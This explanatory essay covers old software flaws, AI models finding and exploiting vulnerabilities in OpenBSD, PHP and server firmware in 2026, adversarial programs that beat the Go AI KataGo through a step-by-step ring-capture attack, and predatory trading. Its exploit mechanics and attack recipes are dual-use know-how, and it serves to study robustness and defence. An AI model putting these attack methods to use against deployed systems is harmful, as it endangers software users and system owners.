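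By then several industries had more to fear from customers who gained by cheating than from outsiders on the network. Satellite broadcasters used an unencrypted signal to disable the smartcard of anyone who stopped paying, and hackers replaced a chip in the customer's own decoder with one that blocked the signal. Anderson and Needham put the cost of such attacks to the satellite television industry at hundreds of millions of pounds. The maker of a prepayment electricity meter protected the amount of money recorded on each token but not the price per unit. People could therefore make tokens priced at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which kept a meter running almost forever.

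### Trust on the early internet

The internet's designers made a similar choice about whom to guard against. In *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988), David Clark, one of its chief architects, set out what they had been trying to do for DARPA, the US military research agency that paid for the work. The main aim was to connect networks that already existed. Below it Clark ranked seven further goals:

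1. Communication continues when networks or the machines that link them fail.
2. The internet supports several types of service.
3. It works over many kinds of network.
4. Different organizations can manage their own parts.
5. It is cost-effective.
6. Connecting a new computer takes little effort.
7. Operators can account for the resources that people use.

Clark stressed that a different order of priorities would have produced a different network. Survival came first because the military sponsor expected to lose equipment in a war, and accounting came last because the sponsor had less interest in billing. Protection against a hostile user is not on the list of goals. So that the network could survive the loss of equipment, the designers left as much of the work as they could to the computers at either end of a connection. Clark conceded that a badly behaved computer could therefore harm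 the network as well as itself. The designers tolerated this because the first experiments involved few programs, which they could control. In 2015 he told the *Washington Post* that he and his colleagues had known untrustworthy people existed but thought they could exclude them.

The email standard that Jonathan Postel wrote in 1982 lets the sending computer state whom a message is from and gives the receiving computer no way to check. When email connected a few hundred research sites, whose administrators often knew one another, a forged sender was mostly a prank. Spammers and fraudsters later used the same gap to hide their identities.

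Internet routing relied on similar trust. Each network announces to its neighbors which addresses it can reach, and for decades the neighbors accepted these announcements and passed them on without checking. In February 2008 Pakistan's state telephone company tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally announced to the rest of the world that YouTube's addresses were in Pakistan. The site was unreachable for about two hours. In 2018 thieves deliberately made a false announcement, diverted customers of a cryptocurrency service to a copy of its website, and took about $150,000. The weakness had been publicly known for years, but cryptocurrency made it profitable because thieves could use a brief diversion to steal money through transfers that nobody could reverse.

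The first large demonstration of what an attacker could do to software built for trusted users came on November 2, 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. It used weaknesses that honest users had lived with for years. A service that reported who was logged in read each request into a 512-byte space without checking the length, and the standard mail program had a debugging feature that let a distant computer run commands. The program also guessed weak passwords and moved between machines whose owners had set them to accept each other's users without a password.

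Morris's program contained an error of its own. To prevent anyone from stopping it by making a machine look already infected, he made one copy in seven keep running regardless, and the accumulated copies slowed machines to a halt. The usual estimate is that it reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, though both numbers are rough guesses.

Within weeks, DARPA funded a center at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to such incidents, and other organizations set up their own. In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under a 1986 law on computer fraud. Administrators repaired the login service and the mail program. The rules for email and routing did not change, because changing them required cooperation from thousands of organizations, most of which had lost nothing. Programmers also kept writing code that copied incoming data into a fixed-size block of memory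 without properly checking its length. One of the most serious flaws that AI models found in 2026 was an error of this kind from 2008.

The earliest electronic car keys sent the same code every time, so a thief could record it and play it back. Needham once used this example to tell Paulson how much damage an insecure start can do. Needham thought that secure keys from the start would have settled the problem. Instead, criminals took up stealing cars this way, and each improvement only continued an arms race.

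### How long flaws last and how many attackers use

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated how long flaws remained in large open-source projects before they were fixed. The average was about four years, but it varied by project, from roughly two years for Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, to seven for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

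They also found that the lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, under which a flaw that has already lasted ten years is no closer to discovery than a new one. With an average of four years, the chance that a flaw lasts more than t years is

e^(−t/4).

By this estimate, about 111 out of 10,000 flaws would survive for 18 years and about 12 for 27 years. Flaws that old are rare, but anyone who searches enough code should expect to find an 18-year-old one. The estimate covers only flaws that somebody eventually repaired, so the true lifetimes may be longer.

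People who find flaws sometimes keep them secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analyzed data from a private group on more than 200 zero-day exploits. On average, a flaw remained publicly unknown for 6.9 years after the group found it. In a typical year, outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection. At that rate, fixing a secret flaw does little to protect the public, since a rival probably does not know about it.

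Attackers leave most published flaws alone. In *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (2020), Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues examined about 76,000 flaws published between 2009 and 2018 and found evidence of real attacks on about 5.5%. The true share is higher, because some victims never notice and others say nothing. Even so, an attacker with a few reliable exploits has little reason to develop thousands more. The 5.5% figure also reflects what attackers found worthwhile when developing an exploit took skilled people days or weeks, and the effort required fell in 2026.

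### Two harmless defects in OpenBSD

Carlini and colleagues spent several weeks in early 2026 searching open-source software with Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the flaw in the video software FFmpeg. They gave the model what was essentially a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain one, and separate copies then worked through the files, starting with the most likely. Each copy read the code for possible vulnerabilities and ran the program to test them.

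The oldest flaw it found was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. When one computer sends data to another, it numbers the bytes, and the receiver reports which ones have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Each report can shrink a gap, remove it or add a new one at the end of the list. The code that maintains this list dates from 1998 and contained two defects.

One flaw was that OpenBSD checked whether the end of each reported range of bytes was plausible but didn't check the start. This is harmless on its own, because a report that bytes −5 to 10 have arrived has the same effect as a report for bytes 1 to 10.

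The other flaw was in the code that adds a gap. If a single report removed the only gap on the list and also required a new one, the code tried to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed, and the machine crashed. This could happen only if the range started at or before the start of the gap and also beyond the highest byte reported so far. No single starting position seems able to meet both conditions.

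The numbers run up to about 4.3 billion and then start again at zero, like the hours on a clock. On a clock, X could count as earlier than Y if going forward from X to Y takes less than six hours. By this rule 1 o'clock is earlier than 3, but 8 o'clock is both earlier than 1 and later than 3, because going forward from 8 to 1 takes five hours, as does going from 3 to 8. The rule works for values that are close together, as the numbers in real traffic always are. Because of the missing check, an attacker could supply a number from the far side of the clock and meet both conditions at once. Anyone who could reach an OpenBSD machine over the network could crash it repeatedly.

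A reviewer who considered each defect separately would have correctly judged the missing check harmless and the faulty list code unreachable. A program with 1,000 individually harmless defects has 499,500 pairs of them, far more than any human team will examine.

The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. That averages at most $20 per run and several hundred dollars per finding. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but that excludes the rest of the search.

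Across all projects, the search produced thousands of potential flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. Professional reviewers checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. By publication in April, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so Carlini and colleagues could describe only a few. For some others, they published a cryptographic fingerprint of the evidence so that readers can later confirm the researchers had it at the time.

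Mythos Preview was also much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at turning flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers without security training asked it one evening to find a way to take over a program remotely and had a working exploit the next morning.

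These results mostly concern one type of flaw, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory. Carlini and colleagues chose it partly because an automatic tool can confirm such errors without false alarms. The tool would not detect Needham and Schroeder's missing name, because every computer in Lowe's attack does exactly what its programmers intended. The count of thousands may therefore provide little information about flaws like the missing name.

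Other companies' models soon produced similar lists of flaws. In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had found a 23-year-old flaw in another part of OpenBSD, 34 flaws in the related system FreeBSD, and ten exploitable flaws in Apple's Safari browser.

### PHP, Java and server firmware

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker take over a server without a password. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes both. In one, a request that used up its allotted memory at a particular moment could leave behind half-finished data, which PHP later treated as valid. In the other, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing to memory that belonged to an earlier request. Ordinary requests also run out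 of memory and cause errors, but almost never at the moment that does damage.

The maintainers had known about part of this for two years. In 2024 a developer fixing something else saw the first signs of the memory problem. The team suspected that an attacker might be able to exploit it but found no concrete way to do so. Every fix they considered had a drawback, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. Without a known attack to force a decision, the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation now calls the delay "a structural failure".

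A known defect in PHP seemed a tolerable risk because no one knew how to trigger it, until August 11, 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to use it to take over a server. Calif was auditing PHP as part of a program to help open-source maintainers, which OpenAI had announced in June in *Patch the Planet* (2026). OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem on the same day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it on August 24. According to OpenAI's October statement, also titled *Patch the Planet*, Calif had used the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz researchers quoted in Sabin's *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (2026) said that a working attack required "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". That complexity had protected PHP while few people had the time or skill to work out such a chain.

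Java, which 90% of Fortune 500 companies use, followed in November. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) reports that Calif used GPT-6 Cyber, an OpenAI model for security research, to find a series of flaws in Java, and notified Oracle, which owns Java, in October. Bruce Dang of Calif called Java "basically critical infrastructure". Government agencies in five countries and several large technology companies helped coordinate the repairs before Oracle released them. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, urged companies to update every system that runs Java.

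On November 30 Anthropic published its account of a flaw that had lasted even longer than the one in FFmpeg. The flaw was in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use for firmware, the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads. It affected the part that lets a machine start up over a network, which companies often use when they install many servers at once. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, explains that EDK II copies each incoming error message into a 504-byte space and miscalculated how much to copy when a message was longer, so the extra data spilled into neighboring memory.

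The mistake resembles the one in the login service that Morris used, but this time many people had checked the code. Maintainers had revised it four times since April 2008, auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had tested it. Researchers had published nine other flaws in the same package in January 2024, but the package had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023. Anthropic's model used only the source code and analyzed what would happen if an error message were abnormally large.

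According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), a Google team found the flaw in May with a system based on Google's Gemini models, before Anthropic's model found it in early September. The project that maintains EDK II published its warning on October 22, more than a month before Anthropic's account. In a laboratory, Google's engineers used the flaw to start an unauthorized operating system on a machine while Secure Boot, the protection meant to prevent this, was still on.

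The flaw was discovered twice within about four months, after eighteen years without a discovery. At Ablon and Bogart's rate of 5.7% a year, an outsider has about a 2% chance of finding a particular secret flaw in four months. Faisal reports that Anthropic took the overlap as a warning that others with similar tools could have found the flaw too. The three reports on PHP within two weeks are similar evidence, though those searches were less independent. Calif was working with an OpenAI model in an OpenAI program, so it is less surprising that Calif and OpenAI found the same problem. Journalists are also more likely to write about a coincidence than about a flaw that only one team found. The cases suggest that flaws now stay secret for less time than they did in 2017, but there are too few cases to give a new rate.

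AI models have also found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. In November, DeepMind's AI agents and human experts needed only weeks to find two problems in an outdated form of RSA, a public-key method, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). One is a way to bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking keys in bulk.

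### Old flaws that nobody attacked

None of these cases proves that an attacker was about to strike. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reported that no real attacks on EDK II were known as of December 2, although exploit code was already public. An attacker needs access to the local network during the few seconds or minutes when a machine is booting over it. The attacker must also know the exact firmware version, or the machine merely crashes. Many thieves would find it easier to steal a password. In 1997 Robert Morris, the father of the worm's author and a senior scientist at the US National Security Agency, told Paulson never to forget "Burglary, Bribery and Blackmail".

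Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did. That is plausible, since nobody has described an earlier attack, but a careful intruder would have left few traces. Ablon and Bogart's data came from people who had kept exploits secret for years, so a lack of known attacks is weak evidence that no one else knew about the flaws.

The examples are also biased. OpenBSD, PHP and EDK II are famous because somebody found their flaws, and nobody can count the programs whose old flaws are still unknown, or those that have none. In one test, Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to search about a thousand open-source projects for crashes, starting from roughly 7,000 points in the code. The model gained full control of the program in ten cases. That is a lot for fully patched software, but it failed to do so from more than 99% of the starting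 points. Cheaper searches increase the number of known flaws whether or not attackers ever become interested in them. A rising count therefore doesn't show that software is getting worse, or that 5.5% of the new discoveries will lead to attacks.

Defenders found all the 2026 flaws described here, using the same tools they worry about others using. But finding a flaw is only the start of their work. The PHP team published 15 security notices between July 1 and mid-October and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The Foundation had arranged a scan with Mythos earlier in the year, but it made repairing the memory problem its top priority only after the August reports.

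The days around the release of the PHP repairs were the most dangerous. Two days before the planned date, details began to spread online, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. The PHP team released the repairs a day early. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that hundreds of websites went offline as a precaution and that the internet company Cloudflare saw attempted attacks. Four weeks later, Slashdot called the flaws "widely exploited" in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026). By then, PHP's maintainers had released repairs for seven more critical flaws. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of these came from an incomplete repair in October.

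A published fix also shows attackers where to look, which helps them against everyone who has not installed it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the EDK II fix could take months to reach machines in use, because each manufacturer has to build and test its own version. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses that run PHP. At least 758,000 of them use versions so old that the project no longer patches them. The security group Cisco Talos estimates that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive the fix.

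## How can a superhuman game player lose to a weak opponent?

Training can give a game program a latent flaw that no programmer wrote. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, beats the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to human amateurs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). Game theorists have precise terms for this kind of weakness, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to explain them.

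### Best response and exploitability

Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. Count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. An opponent who always makes the same choice can expect these results:

| Opponent always plays | Wins | Losses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | +0.10 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.10 |

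A best response is the strategy that does best against one particular, fixed opponent. Here it is to play paper every time. Perfect play, which means choosing each move at random a third of the time, guarantees an average of 0. Exploitability is how much a best response gains beyond what perfect play would allow. If u(r, s) is the average result of strategy r against strategy s, and v is the result between two perfect players, the exploitability of s is

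max_r u(r, s) − v,

which is 0.10 for the player who favors rock.

That player could go a long time without noticing the habit, because their average result is 0 against both a perfect opponent and someone with the same habit. Only an opponent who plays paper more often than scissors wins on average. Always playing paper is the best response to this player, but it is a terrible strategy in general, since it loses every game to scissors and has an exploitability of 1. A best response can be this weak because it only needs to be good against one opponent.

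Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can calculate a best response. Researchers instead train an opponent and measure how well it does. Its success is a lower bound on exploitability, because a best response would do at least as well.

### What self-play leaves out

KataGo learned Go by playing against copies of itself, a method called self-play. Its neural network takes a position and estimates the chance of winning, along with a probability for each possible next move. A search uses these numbers to explore how the game might continue, then picks a move. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search picked and the results of the games. A better network improves the search, which then supplies better moves to learn from.

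In rock-paper-scissors, a crude form of self-play cycles. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each version wins every game against its predecessor, yet the fourth is identical to the first. A remedy mathematicians have known since the 1950s is to train each version against the average of all earlier ones. The average then approaches one third for each move, and its exploitability approaches zero.

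Wang and colleagues note that such idealized forms of self-play provably end in a strategy nobody can exploit. Other researchers had argued that circles should matter less in games like Go as players get stronger. Both points gave some reason to expect a program as strong as KataGo to be hard to exploit.

But the network learns only from the positions that come up. If neither copy's play leads to a certain kind of position, the network isn't trained on it. If both copies misjudge such a position in the same way, neither exploits the other's mistake, so the results of their games do little to correct it.

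*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared self-play with perfect play in games small enough for a computer to solve. It used the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose approach KataGo follows. In Connect Four, the researchers' program made at least one mistake in each of 60 full games, and 78.5% of its moves matched a perfect solver's. On 56 positions created with random moves, the match rate fell to 58.9%. That sample is small, and because the solver picks the fastest win, some of the program's "mistakes" may have been slower wins.

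The other game was Chomp, in which players take turns removing a square from a rectangular board, together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top left corner loses. On a board of 10 by 11 squares, the program matched the solver on only 47.4% of its moves. When Kong and colleagues added the solver's answers to the training, the same kind of network played 60 perfect games out of 60, so it was evidently capable of perfect play on that board, but self-play had not taught it.

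### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Neighboring stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Wang and colleagues started with an untrained network and trained it as an adversary by having it play against frozen copies of KataGo, which did not learn from the games. The adversary had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to the network's internal values. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. An untrained network would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so the researchers began with an early, weak version and switched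 to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

The researchers' first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass, by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then allowed KataGo to pass only when a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

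They repeated the training against the repaired KataGo. This took 14% of KataGo's own training compute and produced an attack that had nothing to do with passing. An essay from 2023, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, gives a recipe for it:

1. The attacker builds a small group in KataGo's territory, with just enough space to be safe from capture.
2. KataGo surrounds this group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
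3. The attacker loosely surrounds the ring from outside.
4. The attacker fills the ring's liberties one at a time, while KataGo makes minor moves elsewhere.
5. The attacker fills the last liberty, captures the whole ring and wins the game.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or two before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring. Even a weak human player could win from the positions that KataGo goes on to lose.

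More search reduced KataGo's losses to the adversary but did not eliminate them. The table shows how often the adversary won at different amounts of search, measured in visits. A visit is roughly one position that the search examines.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

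With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, and the adversary used only 600. Perfect play guarantees at least half the points in a match with alternating colors, so the adversary's 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people later used the attack against several more leading programs.

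The adversary plays Go badly. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice, beat it convincingly. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, points out that this test was flawed because the adversary was still predicting its opponent's moves as if it were facing KataGo. But a stronger player would not depend so heavily on knowing its opponent, and other amateurs also beat the adversary. Its strategy suits one opponent, like that of a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses paper.

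### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the discussion below the 2023 essay. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighboring points on the board. Such a network can count a group's liberties by passing a running total along the stones, with each stone adding the empty points beside it. This works when the group doesn't form a ring. In a ring, the total can go around repeatedly and count the same liberties two or three times. A ring with four liberties might then look as safe as a group with eight or twelve.

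Wu found that the error consistently disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring but kept the position's other important features. He was more than 70% confident that his explanation was broadly right. Part of that explanation is that large rings that are not already safe probably occur in less than 0.1% of the training games, so a method of counting that fails on them still works almost all the time.

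We can estimate how little such an error costs in ordinary play. Suppose it loses KataGo one extra game in a thousand against an equal opponent, so that its win rate falls from 50% to 49.9%. On the Elo scale, which converts win rates into ratings, the loss is

400 × log₁₀(50.1 / 49.9) ≈ 0.7 points.

By comparison, doubling KataGo's speed may add 150 to 250 rating points, according to an estimate on its training website. A developer who cared only about ratings would have had no reason to look for the error.

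### Three attempts at a defense

It is easy to explain to a novice how to avoid the ring attack, so it seemed reasonable to expect that a superhuman program could learn it too. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of teaching it in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025).

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the attack was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning.

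In their second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the adversary, retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's idea that convolutional networks caused the weakness. They built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the program played at the level of top humans.

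All three programs did well against adversaries that had not trained against them, and badly once an adversary had.

| Defense | Adversary's win rate before retraining | Win rate after retraining | Defender's visits per move in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions | 0% | 65% | 4,096 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A few percent | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

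The retrained adversaries won less often when the defender searched more. Tseng and colleagues reported win rates as high as 92% against the first defense and 90% against the second. The adversary that beat the first defense was retrained with only 8% of the compute that had gone into the defense, and the one that beat the second with 26% of the defended program's total compute.

The retrained adversaries in the table still attacked rings, but changed details such as the ring's size or the shape of the stones inside it. A person would find these rings about equally easy to handle, but practice on one shape didn't reliably help KataGo with the next. Another adversary used a new attack, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where the rule against repeating a position stopped it from taking a stone back. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits,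 well above the 64 visits that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play.

The developers added examples of the newer attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that made larger, longer rings, and it won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

The defenses did make attacks harder. A new adversary trained against the program that the nine rounds produced won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. In the arms race, finding attacks was slow and used 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. With faster ways to find attacks, the developers could train against many more, and Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection might eventually protect a Go program completely. Wang and colleagues had also thought that much more such training might make KataGo impractical to exploit.

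The vision transformer result is evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that attributes the flaw to convolutional networks. The scarcity of rings in the training data could still be a cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely cause, because playing only against an equal gives a program little incentive to explore strange positions. They have not shown this directly, since they did not train a Go program by any other method, and the flaw could come from neural networks more generally.

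### Equal strength, unequal exploitability

Strength and robustness don't always rise together, so a developer can't rely on improving one by working on the other. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, September 2026) gives a clear counterexample from a card game that researchers designed for competitions between AI programs. The game's champion, ByteRL, chooses each move with a neural network, without search. Rubin built a program that considers plans for a whole turn, guesses at the cards the opponent may hold, and picks the plan with the best average outcome over those guesses.

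In one version, the new program won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so the two were practically equal. Rubin then trained an attacker against a frozen copy of each. The attacker won 90.1% of its games against ByteRL and 61.9% against the program with search, a 28-point difference that was not visible in the head-to-head result. Since both players have identical decks and take turns going first, perfect play would win half the games. ByteRL's exploitability is therefore at least 40 points, and the other program's is at least about 12.

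The comparison is not exact, because Rubin's program knew the opponent's deck when it faced the attacker and used fewer guesses than in the match against ByteRL. A different attacker might also do better against the search. Search made the program harder to exploit, but more search did not always help. When the number of guesses increased from 16 to 64, the attacker's win rate rose from 61.9% to 69.3%.

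### How poker programs limit exploitability

Poker players know that opponents will look for patterns in their play. Someone who bluffs too often, or never, loses money to anyone who notices. Many poker programs therefore use counterfactual regret minimization, a training method designed to reduce exploitability from the start.

Regret is the difference between what a player scored and what another choice would have scored. Suppose a player chose rock 100 times against an opponent who chose rock 40 times, paper 30 and scissors 30. The player's total is 0, and always playing paper would have scored 10. The regret for paper is 10, or 0.10 per game, so the method now plays paper more often. The opponent's strategy adjusts in the same way. If each player's regret averages at most ε per game over all of training, each player's average strategy has an exploitability of at most 2ε.

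Counterfactual regret minimization does this calculation for every decision in the game. In its basic form, each round of training covers every situation that can occur, including those that neither player would currently choose to enter. Self-play in Go leaves those situations out. Programs that used counterfactual regret minimization have beaten professional poker players.

This approach is hard to apply to larger games. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, few enough for a computer to list easily, but in Rubin's card game there are about 2^101 possibilities for what a player cannot see. Programs for large poker games also have to simplify the game before solving it, and in 2017 Lisý and Bowling showed that several such programs were far more exploitable than their designers had hoped. Researchers who try to limit exploitability can therefore still fail, although they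 have a quantity to measure and reduce.

A related method has worked for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and more possible games than Go. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying it on Go, or training a population of different players, which might discover strategies like the ring attack without being shown them. Wang and colleagues expect training a population to take more compute than self-play.

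### Is KataGo superhuman?

The 2023 essay argued that a program which loses to a strong amateur is not superhuman, whatever else it can do. One reader objected that a program, not Pelrine, had found the winning strategy, using a large amount of compute and unlimited access to KataGo's network. The essay's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that nobody would take away a win over the world champion because a computer had suggested the opening. That seems right about the score of a match, but it is less convincing as a comparison of ability, since no human champion faces an opponent who has tested millions of positions on a copy of the champion's brain.

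The same reader suspected that the flaw belonged to KataGo alone. Without further training, the adversary had won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers answered that even 3.5% was remarkable. A player who won that often against the world's top-ranked human would be rated about 3,245, which is in the world's top 250, yet this adversary lost to a weak amateur. It had won those games by capturing rings, even though it predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's. Pelrine had also beaten Leela Zero by hand. Wu added that the several programs he had tested all badly misjudged positions with rings, and the reader withdrew the objection.

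In 2024, Adam Gleave, who led the research, told Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that his team had started to say "typically superhuman". Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". On average, KataGo plays far better than any human. But Tseng and colleagues also ask whether a program avoids game-losing blunders that a person would not make, and none of the programs they tested did.

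KataGo has continued to improve. Its strongest rated network dates from April 2026, and AI Sensei, a company that offers computer analysis of Go games, reports that KataGo has also released a stronger design based on transformers. The ratings on KataGo's website come only from games between KataGo networks. According to the site, this may inflate the ratings slightly, and the project uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. But networks with similar training may still share a blind spot that games between them would not expose. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was from May 2024, so their results do not establish how the 2026 networks would do against a newly trained adversary.

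In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, won a three-game match against KataGo after losing the first game. He won the last game by 11.5 points, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called him the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had already beaten it.

Shin, the best player in the world, needed favorable conditions to beat KataGo at ordinary Go. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that he began each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. By contrast, an amateur who knew about the rings had beaten an earlier version of KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start.

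## How have market rules that worked for years been exploited?

A trader who finds a weakness in a market's rules can profit from it immediately. The rules are public because traders need to know them, and anyone with an account can look for flaws. Markets are therefore a good place to study what happens to a rule that works well until someone has the means and a reason to exploit it.

### Selling ahead of a forced seller

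Funds that trade with borrowed money have to keep a cushion of their own capital. If a fund's investments lose value, its lenders make a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral, and a fund that cannot meet it has to sell. This rule protects the lender in ordinary conditions, but it also lets anyone who knows the fund's position predict what the fund will have to do next.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, modeled how other traders use that knowledge. Their market contains long-term investors, who buy more as the price falls, and a few large traders with limited capital. With the numbers in their first example, the price is

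p = 100 + X,

where X is the number of shares that the large traders hold. Two traders hold 8 shares each, so the price is 116. One gets into trouble and must sell everything. The other has no need to sell, but sells all 8 of its shares at the same time, and the price falls to 100. It then buys 10 shares, the most it can hold, and the price recovers to 110.

The predator sold its shares at an average of 108 and bought the first 8 back at an average of 104, a gain of 32. The distressed trader also received an average of 108. If the predator had done nothing, the price would have fallen only to 108 and the distressed trader would have received an average of 112, or 32 more in total. The predator's whole gain came from the distressed trader, and the long-term investors as a group neither gained nor lost.

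Competition among predators reduces the damage, since each wants to buy back before the others do. In a second example, where a third of the large traders are in trouble, the model's formulas show the price dropping 3.3 below its final level with two predators, 0.8 below with six, and 0.3 below with 18. A forced seller is therefore most at risk when it has only one or two well-informed rivals.

A predator can also cause the forced sale. Suppose that, in the first example, lenders force a trader to sell if the price drops below 110. The other trader can sell its own 8 shares, which lowers the price to 108 and triggers the forced sale. The lenders' rule is then a latent flaw that a rival can exploit by pushing down the price.

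### Did predators bring down Long-Term Capital Management?

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund run by the celebrated bond trader John Meriwether. It looked for pairs of similar assets with slightly different prices, then bought the cheaper one and sold the other short, meaning it sold a borrowed asset and hoped to buy it back for less. Because the price differences were tiny, LTCM borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. Its investors earned 42.8% after fees in 1995 and 40.8% in 1996. In early 1998 the fund held about $27 of assets for every dollar of its own capital, so a 3.7% fall in their value would have wiped out that capital. According to MacKenzie's *Arbitrage*, this was no more borrowing than usual for a large investment bank.

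On August 17, 1998, Russia defaulted on its domestic debt, and investors rushed into the safest assets, which the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had sold short. The fund lost 44% in August. Its founder, John Meriwether, told investors about the loss in a confidential letter on September 2, and the news leaked immediately. LTCM received at least two margin calls that month. On September 28, banks brought together by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put $3.625 billion into the fund.

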